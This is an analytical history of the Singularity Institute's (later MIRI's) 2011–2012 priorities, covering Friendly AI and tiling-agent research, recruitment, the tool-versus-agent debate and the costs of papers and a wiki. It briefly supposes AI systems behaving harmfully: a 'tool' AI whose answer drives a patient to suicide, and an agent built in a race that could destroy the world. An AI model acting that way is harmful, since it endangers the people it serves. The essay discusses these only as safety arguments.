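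The same appeal matches the Institute's achievements to the numbered sections of its 2011 plan. Of the eleven examples, two belong to the first of its three strategies, solving research problems, while seven belong to gathering resources and two to improving the organisation. The Institute offered them as "just a few examples", and two of the seven, some progress in decision theory and a set of forthcoming articles, are really research. Still, research was not getting most of the work, and the balance of examples fits what Muehlhauser had written in June about how the staff spent their time. Research on AI risk was taking about 40% of Shulman's time, 25% of Muehlhauser's own and 90% of Sotala's, or roughly one and a half full-time people, plus smaller contributions from others. Yudkowsky was helping to launch CFAR before going back to research.

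In November 2012 Muehlhauser published *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a guide for individuals that divides the work into three kinds. Meta-work means building money, skills and a community. Strategy work means finding out which interventions would help, and direct work means carrying them out, for example by doing technical research or promoting safety. The guide orders them by sequence. Meta-work is useful whichever intervention turns out best, and it funds strategy work, which shows what direct work to do. Muehlhauser thought the field was still at an early stage of strategy work, and he put question marks after the kinds of direct work he listed, including research on safe AGI designs.

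A sequence like this does not show how a donor should divide money between the stages, but Muehlhauser advised people who mostly did meta-work to also give a small amount, perhaps $15 a month, to strategy or direct work. Otherwise they might never move on from meta-work, as he had seen happen around the Institute. He added that humans needed this rule, though a perfectly rational agent might not.

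A month later the Institute announced its own shift to research. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) describes the Institute's first twelve years as largely movement-building and declares "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The Institute had sold the Summit and put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. It planned to spend a much larger share of future donations on research and to try to recruit enough mathematicians to launch a Friendly AI team.

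This seems to conflict with the guide, which left open whether research on safe designs was the right kind of direct work. Muehlhauser had partly addressed the point in the comments under the guide, where he wrote that he expected technical work to produce strategic insights too, such as how hard the problems were. A reader replied that the Institute would learn about its own path to AGI from the mathematics of Friendly AI, but not about the many other paths. The December appeal does not address the question, but it includes a note that the Institute was still surveying other projects for "likely cost and strategic impact", more than six months after Muehlhauser had described the wiki as undergoing cost-benefit analysis.

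### Where the six candidates stood

| Candidate | August 2011 plan | May–June 2012 proposals | November–December 2012 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI research | First core strategy; two more researchers at Level Two | Last posted; no cost estimate for the team | Separate fund from the Summit sale | Direct progress on the mission |
| Strategic research | Last item under the first strategy | Eighth posted | Comes before direct work in the guide | Shows which interventions would help |
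| Academic papers | First near-term priority | Second posted; prices for some papers | Several more planned | Progress, credibility and recruits |
| Outreach to AI researchers | No item of its own | Seventh posted; no cost estimate | A possible kind of direct work; absent from the December plans | More careful AGI builders |
| Singularity Summit | Fourth near-term priority; no extra money needed | No proposal | Sold | Publicity, income and some recruits |
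| Rationality training | A task for a new organisation | No proposal | Separate organisation | Lets the Institute focus on AI |

The Summit and rationality training changed position the most, since the Institute ran both in 2011 and neither by the end of 2012. Friendly AI research was at first a long-term aim and later had money set aside for it. Outreach to AI researchers was added and then became less prominent. The 2011 plan mentions meeting professors, but to find recruits among their students rather than to make the builders of AGI more cautious. Papers changed position the least. Strategic research gained its own proposal, and the guide presented it as the step that should direct all later ones.

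### The criteria behind the lists

Most of the reasons the Institute gave fall under six criteria: direct effect on the mission, usefulness under many strategies, the ability to pay for itself, credibility, recruitment and comparative advantage. The Institute did not list or weight these criteria itself.

The argument for research, and above all for Friendly AI research, was its direct effect on the mission. Meta-work was favoured because it would be useful under many strategies, but Muehlhauser also made this argument for building towards a Friendly AI team. He did not think it obvious that the Institute should eventually host such a team, but he argued that working towards one would strengthen the organisation and supply it with able, trustworthy people, whatever it decided later.

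The Summit did best at covering its own costs, and the 2011 plan allowed for more Summits abroad only if they could make a profit. This made the Summit a weaker choice for donors, because an extra dollar would add little.

Credibility and recruitment appear throughout the documents, usually together. The Institute wanted papers partly so that talented researchers would take it seriously, and it valued the Summit, Yudkowsky's books and the proposed summer programme partly for the people they might bring in. Credibility and recruitment are valuable mainly because they lead to research later, so a donor would double-count some of the value by treating a paper's credibility, the recruits it attracted and those recruits' later work as three separate benefits.

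The Institute moved some work elsewhere because of comparative advantage. In a progress report, it gave "branding confusion" as a reason to move rationality education elsewhere, so that its own staff could concentrate on AI risk. It applied the same reasoning when it proposed paying outside academics for papers it lacked the resources to write. It had already granted the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 for a paper on decision theory.

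Without weights, the criteria are not enough to choose between, say, a paper that makes the Institute more credible and a summer programme that finds one brilliant student. The right weights also depend on what a charity lacks. If it has money but nobody to hire, recruitment matters most, and if it has candidates but cannot pay them, a donation does more good as a salary. In December 2012 the Institute wrote that many qualified researchers were now available "if we can afford to hire them", which suggests that it had become short of money rather than people. But in the same appeal it promised to "try hard" to find enough top mathematicians for the Friendly AI team, so it was still short of people for that team, the most ambitious of the six options.

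## Why was Friendly AI research central to the mission but late in the budget?

In 2012 the Institute thought that a Friendly AI could make the future permanently safe, but it could not afford the team it wanted to design one and knew of hardly anyone who could join. It therefore spent first on finding donors and recruits. The lack of money and people was a good reason to delay hiring a team but a weaker reason to delay the research, since the first long draft on the central problem needed only two main researchers and two workshops.

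### Can a machine rewrite itself and keep its goal?

Suppose an AI has the goal of curing diseases and can improve its own code. Before it installs a new version, it needs to verify that the new version will still try to cure diseases. It could test the new version on thousands of examples, but any test can miss a fault, and the risk grows with every rewrite. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of remaining intact after 1,000 rewrites.

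This is why Yudkowsky wanted something closer to mathematical proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that a proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth rewrite is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky thought proofs might suit certain rewrites at an early stage, inside the predictable environment of a computer chip, but he did not expect them to make an AI absolutely safe.

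An agent "tiles" if it builds agents much like itself, with the same goals, which then do the same. The difficulty, as LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes it, is how the first agent can trust the later ones. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it can prove in a formal system *T* that the action is safe for its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee:

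If *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *T* can prove "if *T* proves P, then P" only when *T* already proves P. A system that proved the guarantee for every action would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The agent can still trust a successor that reasons in a slightly weaker system, but that successor can trust only one that reasons in a still weaker system. An agent that starts 100 levels up can approve 100 rewrites in a row, and then it has to stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

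They found partial ways around the problem for agents that reason with certainty, but did not solve it for agents that deal in probabilities or have limited computing power, and both would be true of any real AI. Yudkowsky admitted that the work was very far from how a realistic AI would operate, but defended it by comparison with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not give anyone a working chess program, he argued, but a person who cannot describe even that is confused about the game.

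One reader doubted the comparison, arguing that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly turn out to be irrelevant. The reader thought it would be better to spread rationality and concern for global welfare now, and to work on safety once people could see what AGI looked like. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because researchers can say exactly what it fails to do.

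The ten billion figure was only a guess, but the advice to wait looks fairly good in hindsight. The leading AI systems turned out to be neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and nobody writes down the systems' goals as a formula that people could prove theorems about.

### A few million dollars a year

In July 2012, Muehlhauser explained the order of the Institute's spending in reply to Karnofsky's complaint that its activities did not match its goals. He wrote that a Friendly AI team needed at least a few million dollars a year, and a pool of able, altruistic people who cared about AI risk that was large enough for a few of them to be suitable. The Institute used LessWrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction to attract both the money and the people.

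At $3 million a year, a team would have cost four to six times the Institute's income in the year before Karnofsky's interview. Even with the extra $500,000 in the 2011 plan, the budget would have covered only about a third of that. MIRI's income was still only $1.6 million in 2015. Its next director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security.

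So the Institute could not have hired a full team in 2011 or 2012, and any money a donor earmarked for one would have been saved for later. Stating the problems did not require $3 million, and Muehlhauser's proposed $40,000 write-up, "Open Problems in Friendly AI", was meant to do that. Muehlhauser's *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) also treats the write-up as a recruiting tool, since even mathematicians who did not care about AI risk might want to work on interesting problems. Until it existed, the Institute was asking people to consider a career in a subject they could not easily look up.

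MIRI was slow to write up its open problems. The 2013 tiling draft was the second publication in the Open Problems series. In October of that year, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he still needed to describe a batch of open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft", according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Money was not the main obstacle by then. Yudkowsky was the person who could write up the problems, and he had been helping to launch CFAR through much of 2012.

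When the tiling draft appeared, one reader wrote that a year earlier the organisation had seemed to be "stalling" and spending its money on fan fiction and popular books. The reader conceded that this might have been unfair and was impressed by the new work. If published mathematics could win over this sceptic, a cheap early write-up might also have helped with fundraising and recruitment.

### Finding "superhero mathematicians"

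*Building toward a Friendly AI team* lists six traits that members would need. They would have to be good enough at mathematics to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, because they would need to invent a lot of new mathematics. They would have to be trustworthy, because most of the work would be on AI architectures that could be dangerous if other people obtained them, and altruistic, because the fate of humanity might depend on the team. They would also need to be hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing AI risk that they would not take their knowledge to a hedge fund or Google. Muehlhauser called such people "superhero mathematicians" and thought there might be almost none alive.

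He therefore proposed to create some in five steps. The Institute would find people with the mathematical ability, which he considered the hardest of the traits to change, and train them in rationality and AI risk. It would then focus on the few who became deeply committed, select the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of those, and try them out for three months before choosing the team.

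An invented example shows how much depended on the training. Suppose that 500 young people a year have the mathematical ability, and that one in five of them has each of the other five traits, independently. Then 500 × (1/5)⁵ = 0.16 people a year would qualify, or about one every six years. If training raised each share to two in five, about five people a year would qualify. Real traits tend to occur together, so the true numbers would be less extreme. Still, the Institute had a fairly good idea of how to find mathematical talent but very little evidence that it could make people altruistic or trustworthy.

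Muehlhauser had promised that building towards a Friendly AI team would give the Institute a stronger organisation and better people even if it never hosted one. He was right about the organisation, where he had in mind things like bookkeeping, slides for major donors and an endowment for core researchers. But a charity that only ran conferences would want most of these too, so they are no reason to build towards a Friendly AI team in particular.

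The value of the people trained depends on what they would do without a team. Some could work on strategy or at a university. But Muehlhauser worried about members leaving with "potentially dangerous knowledge", and if a scheme trains many people and keeps only a few, most of them will leave. If enough of them built more capable AI, the effort could do harm. Even a guaranteed benefit might be smaller than what the same money would achieve elsewhere, which was the comparison Sotala had asked for.

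Later events partly support Muehlhauser. In 2016 Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with having inspired, assisted or incubated a number of researchers who were doing useful work, and counted this in favour of a grant. Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist, helped refine the tiling research at a workshop in November 2012, and by 2016 he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors on AI. But he was already a research associate of the Institute when Muehlhauser published the recruiting plan, so his involvement can't be credited to the plan.

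### Who should be on the team?

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who often wrote about ethics and decision theory, thought some of the six traits worked against each other. Dai argued that a highly rational person would be very unsure what is morally right and might not count as altruistic. Such a person would probably think reducing AI risk was the best thing to do at the moment, but would be ready to drop it if the evidence changed. Dai preferred the more rational candidate to the more altruistic one, and wanted people who suspected a flaw in every idea.

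One reader replied that a person who is unsure whether to be selfish or altruistic should still act more altruistically than most, because a small sacrifice can help others a great deal. The reader also thought that a large difference in altruism should outweigh a small one in rationality. Another reader took "trustworthy" to mean loyal to the project. This makes Dai's worry harder to answer, because the Institute wanted people who would stay, even though Dai wanted them to leave if they came to think the project was wrong.

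Dai also understood the plan to mean one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and a team of mathematicians, and questioned who would then notice Yudkowsky's mistakes. Dai wrote that if the Institute could not find a second such person, that was "enough reason to not build an FAI team". Muehlhauser thanked Dai and said he was writing a follow-up that would take the points into account. Other readers complained that the Institute treated mathematical and philosophical talent as nearly the same thing. Dai's objection seems right. A mathematician can check whether a proof follows from its axioms, but the project could also fail because the axioms described the wrong goal.

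The olympiad requirement annoyed more people. A former medallist in an international science olympiad had nearly missed the first round by putting off the homework, and thought the questions had been quite easy. Two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". Medals were therefore weak evidence of altruism or commitment. Considering only IMO medallists would also leave the Institute with fewer than 500 candidates a year, and companies were already pursuing them. An IMO gold medallist disagreed that companies were doing this, having received no such call or email in 20 years.

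Muehlhauser pointed out that he had written "medal-winning level" and did not require a medal. Another defender of the standard asked for better predictors of raw ability than the IMO, the Putnam competition for undergraduates, or a perfect SAT mathematics score at an early age. Somebody suggested original research, but few teenagers have done any, and a supervisor often plans the work of those who have. Christiano, who described himself as a very marginal medallist, thought that contests missed most people of similar ability but had far fewer false positives than almost any other early sign. This is a good reason to look for candidates through contests, but it does not help with the other five traits.

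The Institute also wanted recruits to be young because, Muehlhauser said, young people were more open to radical ideas, had no established careers to protect, and were better at inventing new mathematics. He planned to reach them through a summer camp called SPARC, cheaply printed chapters of the Harry Potter story and copies of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. With more money, he would also have sponsored contests and arranged a series of conversations for promising students.

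A reader asked Muehlhauser whether he would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was 60, and when Yudkowsky, at 32, would have to leave the team. Muehlhauser said that the Institute was not closed to older people. Another reader quoted a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked around their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of the peak, although the average quality of each contribution did not change. The same reader then recalled once citing studies that found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive. Because the evidence was mixed, the case for recruiting young people had to rest on their openness and their not yet being committed to a career. A drawback was that a talented teenager might need five to ten years of study before doing research.

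### Would a "tool" be safer?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky raised a more basic doubt about whether the research was worth doing at all. Even if the Institute finished a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument for its safety, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching it on would end in catastrophe. The proof might contain an error, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might have a false picture of the world that became apparent only later. He quoted Dai's comment that cryptographers still made such mistakes after decades of proving their systems secure. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute had always called Friendly AI very hard, so the objection mattered only if there was a better option.

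Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action itself. Karnofsky argued that almost all existing software could run as a tool, and that a tool with general intelligence could help people so much with the Friendly AI problem that earlier work on it would hardly matter. On that view, any Friendly AI research that donors funded in 2012 would soon be obsolete.

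Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that "just show me the plan" is much simpler in English than in mathematics. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and nobody could check by hand that a proposed protein would cure cancer. The programmers would have to specify what counts as a good explanation, and they could get this wrong. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a tool AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and removes the disease at no cost.

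He also denied that tool AI would make the Institute's work useless. He argued that a tool, like an agent, would need a model of the world and of its user, and he would want nearly the same team to build either. Somebody who improves sales for an orange company, he wrote, can do the same for a banana company. He conceded that a tool that never rewrote itself would remove the part of the work that dealt with self-modification. This concession was larger than he made it sound, because self-modification was the subject of the tiling research that he and Herreshoff published the next year.

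Muehlhauser answered that teams would have an incentive to build agents because agents are more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had partly anticipated this argument. He had written that programmers who ignored ordinary caution to win a race would probably ignore Friendliness theory too, so it would be better to work on stopping them. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI team would consist of experts who could judge which designs were safe, including tools, and would not be tied to one design. Karnofsky responded that a charity with such a broad mission gives donors less to check, so it has to be more impressive overall.

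Events since then have favoured Muehlhauser on incentives. Developers first offered large language models mostly as systems that answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected, but within a few years they were letting the models browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Karnofsky was right, however, that some routes to AGI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, would rule out a clean tool mode, and that most of these would also rule out Friendliness theory. A trained neural network is a black box in much the same way, though it is not a copy of a mind.

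### What the research produced

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Mihaly Barasz attended the November 2012 workshop, which led to the tiling work and to Christiano's "probabilistic metamathematics", an attempt to let a system reason about its own beliefs using probabilities. After another workshop in April 2013, MIRI developed a broader technical programme called Agent Foundations. Much of it concerned how a system should reason about computations like its own and how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

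In 2016, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then directed, carried out the most thorough outside test. MIRI chose five recent results, giving some preference to work by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked. Four technical advisors and eight academics took part in the reviews, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from one paper on reflective reasoning. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI spent roughly $2.5 million over the 18 months in which it produced these papers and other work.

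MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, still called the reviews a very valuable record of expert opinion. MIRI was right to warn against judging an unusual field by a quick reading, but its prediction also meant that a poor review could hardly count against the work. Of the advisors, Christiano had thought about these subjects the longest and tended to be the most optimistic. He had also worked with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy had tried to keep their joint papers out of the sample.

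The advisors' view of the agenda's relevance has mattered more in the long run. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which is how AI has since developed. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. Its reasons for the grant included its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work to explain the problem of giving AI the right values, and the researchers MIRI had encouraged. The last two are closer to what the Institute had called movement-building than to the mathematics.

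The grants then grew. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) cites a very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher as a main reason for awarding $3.75 million over three years. The review was of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of the advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years. MIRI (2020) announced $7,703,750 more, also over two years, and expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget. The four awards total about $14.6 million.

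MIRI now had more than the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had asked for. Since 2017 it had put its largest effort into new research directions, mostly in private. Soares said he was most excited about an attempt to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on today's method of training neural networks. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes him as saying that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly for the time they thought remained before AGI.

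This verdict did not cover Agent Foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. In the same year Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. But the failure counts against the order of spending the Institute had defended in 2012. Its leaders had thought they lacked money and people, but in 2020, when MIRI spent more than $7.4 million, they had no approach they believed in. Because so much of the work was private, donors could not judge what had gone wrong.

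### Where the research stands now

MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. The team was the closest thing MIRI had to the Friendly AI team it had once called a key part of its strategy. MIRI had turned to policy and public communication.

Work on the tiling problem continued after the change. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to agents that weigh outcomes by their probability, a case that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had left open. Stuart Armstrong had noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he had not shown that they would keep their goals. Demski and colleagues sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about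 its situation. This is progress on the original question, but it still concerns idealised agents.

Most alignment research now starts from trained models. Researchers reward or correct a model's answers, test how it behaves, monitor what it does and try to interpret its internal workings. Some people at MIRI had also moved in this direction. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then on its staff, compared eleven proposals for making advanced machine learning systems safe. Unlike the tiling work, these methods can be tried on real systems, which is a great advantage. But they rely heavily on the kind of testing that Yudkowsky thought too weak for an AI that rewrites itself many times. A developer who uses one model to help train the next faces a version of Yudkowsky's problem and cannot yet solve it with his kind of proof. In June 2026 a LessWrong post on the safety of AI systems that keep learning after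 release still linked to the tiling draft.

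## What were strategic research and academic papers expected to buy?

Friendly AI theory was a bet that the people who built AGI would be able to use it, which has so far gone badly. Strategic research was meant to find out which ways of reducing AI risk were worth trying. Papers were meant to get those findings to people who could use them, along with much of the reasoning that the Institute had never written down.

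### Finding out before acting

Decision theorists call the benefit of a study its value of information. Suppose a donor can spend a budget on one of two options. Option A is certain to do 1 unit of good. Option B has a 0.3 chance of doing 3 units and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.9. A donor who knows nothing more should choose A.

Now suppose a study can show for certain whether B works. The donor chooses B if it does and A if it doesn't, and can expect:

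0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6

The money for the study comes out of the same budget. If returns are proportional to spending, and the study takes a share *c* of the budget, the donor can expect 1.6 × (1 − *c*). This is more than 1 as long as *c* is below 0.375, so the study is worth up to 37.5% of the budget. It helps only in the 30% of cases where it changes the donor's mind; otherwise the donor pays for it and still chooses A.

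Real studies can be wrong. If this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, it correctly recommends B in 24% of cases and wrongly recommends it in 14%, where the donor gets nothing. In the remaining 62% it recommends A. The donor can then expect 0.24 × 3 + 0.62 × 1 = 1.34 units. People can also ignore a study, which is equally bad for its value:

| The study | Expected good, before its cost | Most it is worth, as a share of the budget |
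|---|---|---|
| Always right, always followed | 1.6 | 37.5% |
| Right 80% of the time, always followed | 1.34 | 25% |
| Right two times in three, always followed | 1.17 | 14% |
| Right 54% of the time, always followed | 1.0 | Nothing |
| Always right, followed half the time | 1.3 | 23% |

Muehlhauser's November 2012 guide put strategic research first. The argument for doing so holds only if the options are close enough for new evidence to change the choice, the research is reasonably reliable, and somebody acts on it.

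### The proposal of June 2012

Muehlhauser's proposal for strategic research, posted on 6 June, began with an example from nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen had analysed reactor safety and correctly predicted several details of the later accident at Three Mile Island that previous experts had missed. Muehlhauser thought the accident might not have happened if people had heeded the analysis.

One reader asked how a policy maker could have known in advance to listen to Rasmussen. With enough experts making predictions, one will turn out to be right and be easy to pick out afterwards. Someone replied that Rasmussen had used Bayesian statistics while everyone else relied on other statistical methods or intuition. The first reader doubted that this explained much and gave more credit to Rasmussen's fault tree, a diagram that traces how failures of single components can combine to make the whole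 plant fail. If a reactor loses its cooling only when two independent pumps both fail, and each fails 1% of the time, the chance of losing cooling is 0.01%.

The objection is strong, and the fault tree makes it stronger, because engineers can look up how often pumps fail but nobody in 2012 had failure rates for the parts of an AGI. Another reader argued in Muehlhauser's favour that stories of disasters averted because someone listened to an expert may be hard to find. Good strategic research might therefore look less useful than it is.

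According to the proposal, Salamon and others were already building a model of AI risk in MATLAB, a program for numerical calculation, and the Institute was studying scientists who had given up research they thought dangerous. With more money, the Institute could study how to make safer technologies arrive before riskier ones, build economic models of self-improving AI and of whole brain emulations (copies of human brains running as software), and work out which subjects people should avoid discussing in public. Muehlhauser compared AGI discoveries to the DNA of an artificial supervirus, which nobody should publish, but said research on safe goals for an AGI might benefit from many people working on it. He added that it was often hard to tell whether a subject should be kept secret or discussed openly.

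He did not say what these projects would cost or which decision each might change. The study of secrecy had the clearest use, because every time the Institute finished a paper, it had to decide whether to publish it. The economic models had less bearing on the choices donors or researchers faced.

Readers had some reason to worry that nobody would use the results. One asked about an earlier project that the Institute seemed, from the outside, to have put a fair amount of work into, finished, and then largely forgotten. Another closed the browser tab after seeing that the project needed Java. Muehlhauser said he might reuse the work for a paper on predicting AI. A third reader had never heard of the MATLAB model, and worried about missing projects or not noticing when the Institute quietly dropped them.

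Muehlhauser ended by conceding that, as long as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked on AI risk, it probably had an advantage over his own organisation in producing strategic research that people could act on. He cited FHI's roadmap for whole brain emulation and the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A donor who accepted the argument for strategic research therefore had a reason to give to FHI instead.

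The two groups were less separate than this suggests. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom 2011) was already planned as a joint paper between the two organisations, and Shulman later wrote about selecting embryos for intelligence with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led FHI. These collaborations make the concession harder to use, because a donation to either group partly paid for the other's work.

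### Why write papers?

Much of what the Institute knew about strategy was unavailable to outsiders. In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, Muehlhauser wrote that most research on AI risk was in the heads and private documents of people such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and FHI's Stuart Armstrong. By his account, when a very able mathematician read the published material and complained that parts of it made no sense, the staff would agree, explain that the material was missing four of the 55 pieces nobody had written up, and supply them in conversation. This could work well, but they had to repeat it for each new mathematician.

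Nick Beckstead had similarly complained that the Institute's presentations of its views lacked clarity, completeness and signs of credibility. The writer Chris Hallquist had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, but found that even the best guesses about the steps missing from Yudkowsky's argument left very little to work with.

On 20 June 2012 Alyssa Vance argued on LessWrong that academic papers are a terrible place to discuss ideas because they take months or years to appear, most people outside universities can't get them, and hardly anyone reads them. Vance added that journals reject good work and favour authors from prestigious universities. Vance also pointed out that the Institute's ideas and most of its people had come from outside academia. By Vance's count, Salamon was the only director or staff member with an academic background, and Salamon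 had left a PhD to join.

Muehlhauser agreed that papers were a bad place for discussion and said the Institute did not use them that way. The day before, he had talked with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Salamon for three hours and covered more than a 20-page paper could. He wanted papers because they could interest clever people whom cheaper methods did not reach, and save the staff from explaining everything in person. They would also give the Institute some prestige, show that it could do serious research, and force its researchers to write clearly and cite related work. He said he had not even thought to list original research, though papers sometimes contained it.

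A donor who paid for papers was therefore paying mostly for communication and recruitment. Those are reasonable things to fund, but there are other ways to achieve them. Vance asked why the Institute did not just put well-organised articles with citations on its website, where most people already read its papers. Muehlhauser answered that busy scientists use peer review to decide what to read, and that once an article was good enough for a journal, publishing it there took little extra work. He said the Institute could go elsewhere if a journal demanded 30 hours of useless revisions, because its researchers' careers did not depend on any particular journal. Vance had heard of a paper that took hundreds of hours to get published.

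Vance also asked who had joined because of a paper. Muehlhauser was still collecting the evidence and did not have permission to share most of it, but he named Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had both come to existential risk through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". They are good examples of what a paper can do, but weaker evidence for the Institute's own papers, since Bostrom wrote this one.

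In a comment on the wiki proposal, Muehlhauser wrote that single articles rarely persuade people to care about AI risk, because each reader has a different list of objections and no article can answer them all. He thought papers mostly helped people who already accepted the premises but had not noticed what followed from them.

The best evidence on readers came a year later and partly supports Vance. MIRI (2013) called its explanatory papers highly useful because thousands of people read them on its website and staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts each month, not because many people found them in journals or books. Articles without a journal's name on them could have reached most of the same people, though some might have taken them less seriously.

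### Twenty thousand dollars for a philosopher

*Funding Good Research* (2012) described how the Institute could also pay other people to write papers. It would think of a paper it wanted, approach a few productive academics who could write it, and comment on the drafts. The Institute gave Rachael Briggs a grant to write an introduction to timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky's theory was that an agent should choose as if it were determining the result of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in an exact copy of the agent or an accurate prediction of it. The Institute required Briggs to publish in one of ten named journals. *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice picked a paper by Briggs as one of the ten best of the year.

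Readers disagreed about whether $20,000 was a lot. One consultant calculated that it would buy about 12 days of their time at the rate their employer charged. Another reader noted that the American Educational Research Association offered up to $20,000 for a one-year project and required only an article fit to submit to a journal. But academics usually live on several grants and a teaching salary, so the association's grants don't show what a year of work costs. One defender of the grant said the paper would take many months because Briggs had to condense 200 pages of material into 20 or 30.

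The price made most sense if the Institute was paying for the author's reputation. One commenter thought $20,000 was a lot for a journal article, but that one paper by Briggs would get more attention from philosophers than dozens by other people. Another warned that an author without a strong record in journals of that kind could hardly guarantee getting past their referees. Someone replied that a name and an affiliation good enough for those journals might be the most valuable part of the purchase.

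One reader preferred a prize. The Institute would announce a topic and a sum, and might get several papers from different fields, including some by good researchers it had never heard of. However, a strong researcher may not work for months on the chance of being paid. The reader also suggested splitting the money into a $10,000 grant and a $10,000 prize and comparing the results. This was a good idea, though a single trial of each would have given little evidence about which works better.

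One reader also asked what would happen if Briggs decided the theory did not work. Another thought this would be the best result, because the Institute would stop spending time on a dead end. This is again the value of information, and it depends on an author who is free to reach an unwelcome answer and a funder who would act on it.

In 2013 MIRI published a short introduction to the theory by Alex Altair, one of its research fellows. The theory still had trouble gaining traction among academic philosophers, the audience that Briggs's reputation was supposed to reach. A decision theorist who had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on a later version gave reasons for this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The referee also thought their account was wrong, and a better-known author could not have fixed that.

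### A wiki for $462,000

The wiki was the largest attempt to put the unwritten material into writing. Muehlhauser thought a linear article was the wrong format for it. The philosopher David Chalmers had written 65 clear pages on the subject in 2010 and could answer only a fraction of the objections. In a wiki, a reader who already believed that AGI was near could go straight to the articles on whether people could keep it confined.

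Only selected authors could write or edit articles. The plan listed about 110 articles, most of which would contain research that had not appeared even in a blog post. The estimated cost of $462,000 came to about $4,200 an article, or about $5,700 if staff worked the 80 hours a week that Muehlhauser wrote by mistake. Either way, an article would cost much less than Briggs's paper and about as much as one of the short primers.

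One reader thought the site itself was too expensive, since free wiki software already existed. Even with a generous $500 a month for hosting, the $30,000 budget would pay for 720 hours of design at the Institute's rate of $25 an hour. Others replied that running a site mostly takes people's labor. The person who fought spam on LessWrong's wiki spent 5 to 15 minutes on it every day.

A more worrying objection was that most wikis die. Muehlhauser planned to pay editors because he had no hope of doing the work entirely with volunteers, and far fewer than 20% of the people who offered to help turned out to be useful. But the person who ran FHI's private wiki wrote that it had not been a great success, and was not confident that enough people had the time to keep a public one going. Muehlhauser blamed that wiki's small budget. Asked whether he was sure that money would keep his own active, he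 answered, "Not 100%, obviously." His wiki's budget also ended after 24 months, so paying editors would only have postponed the problem.

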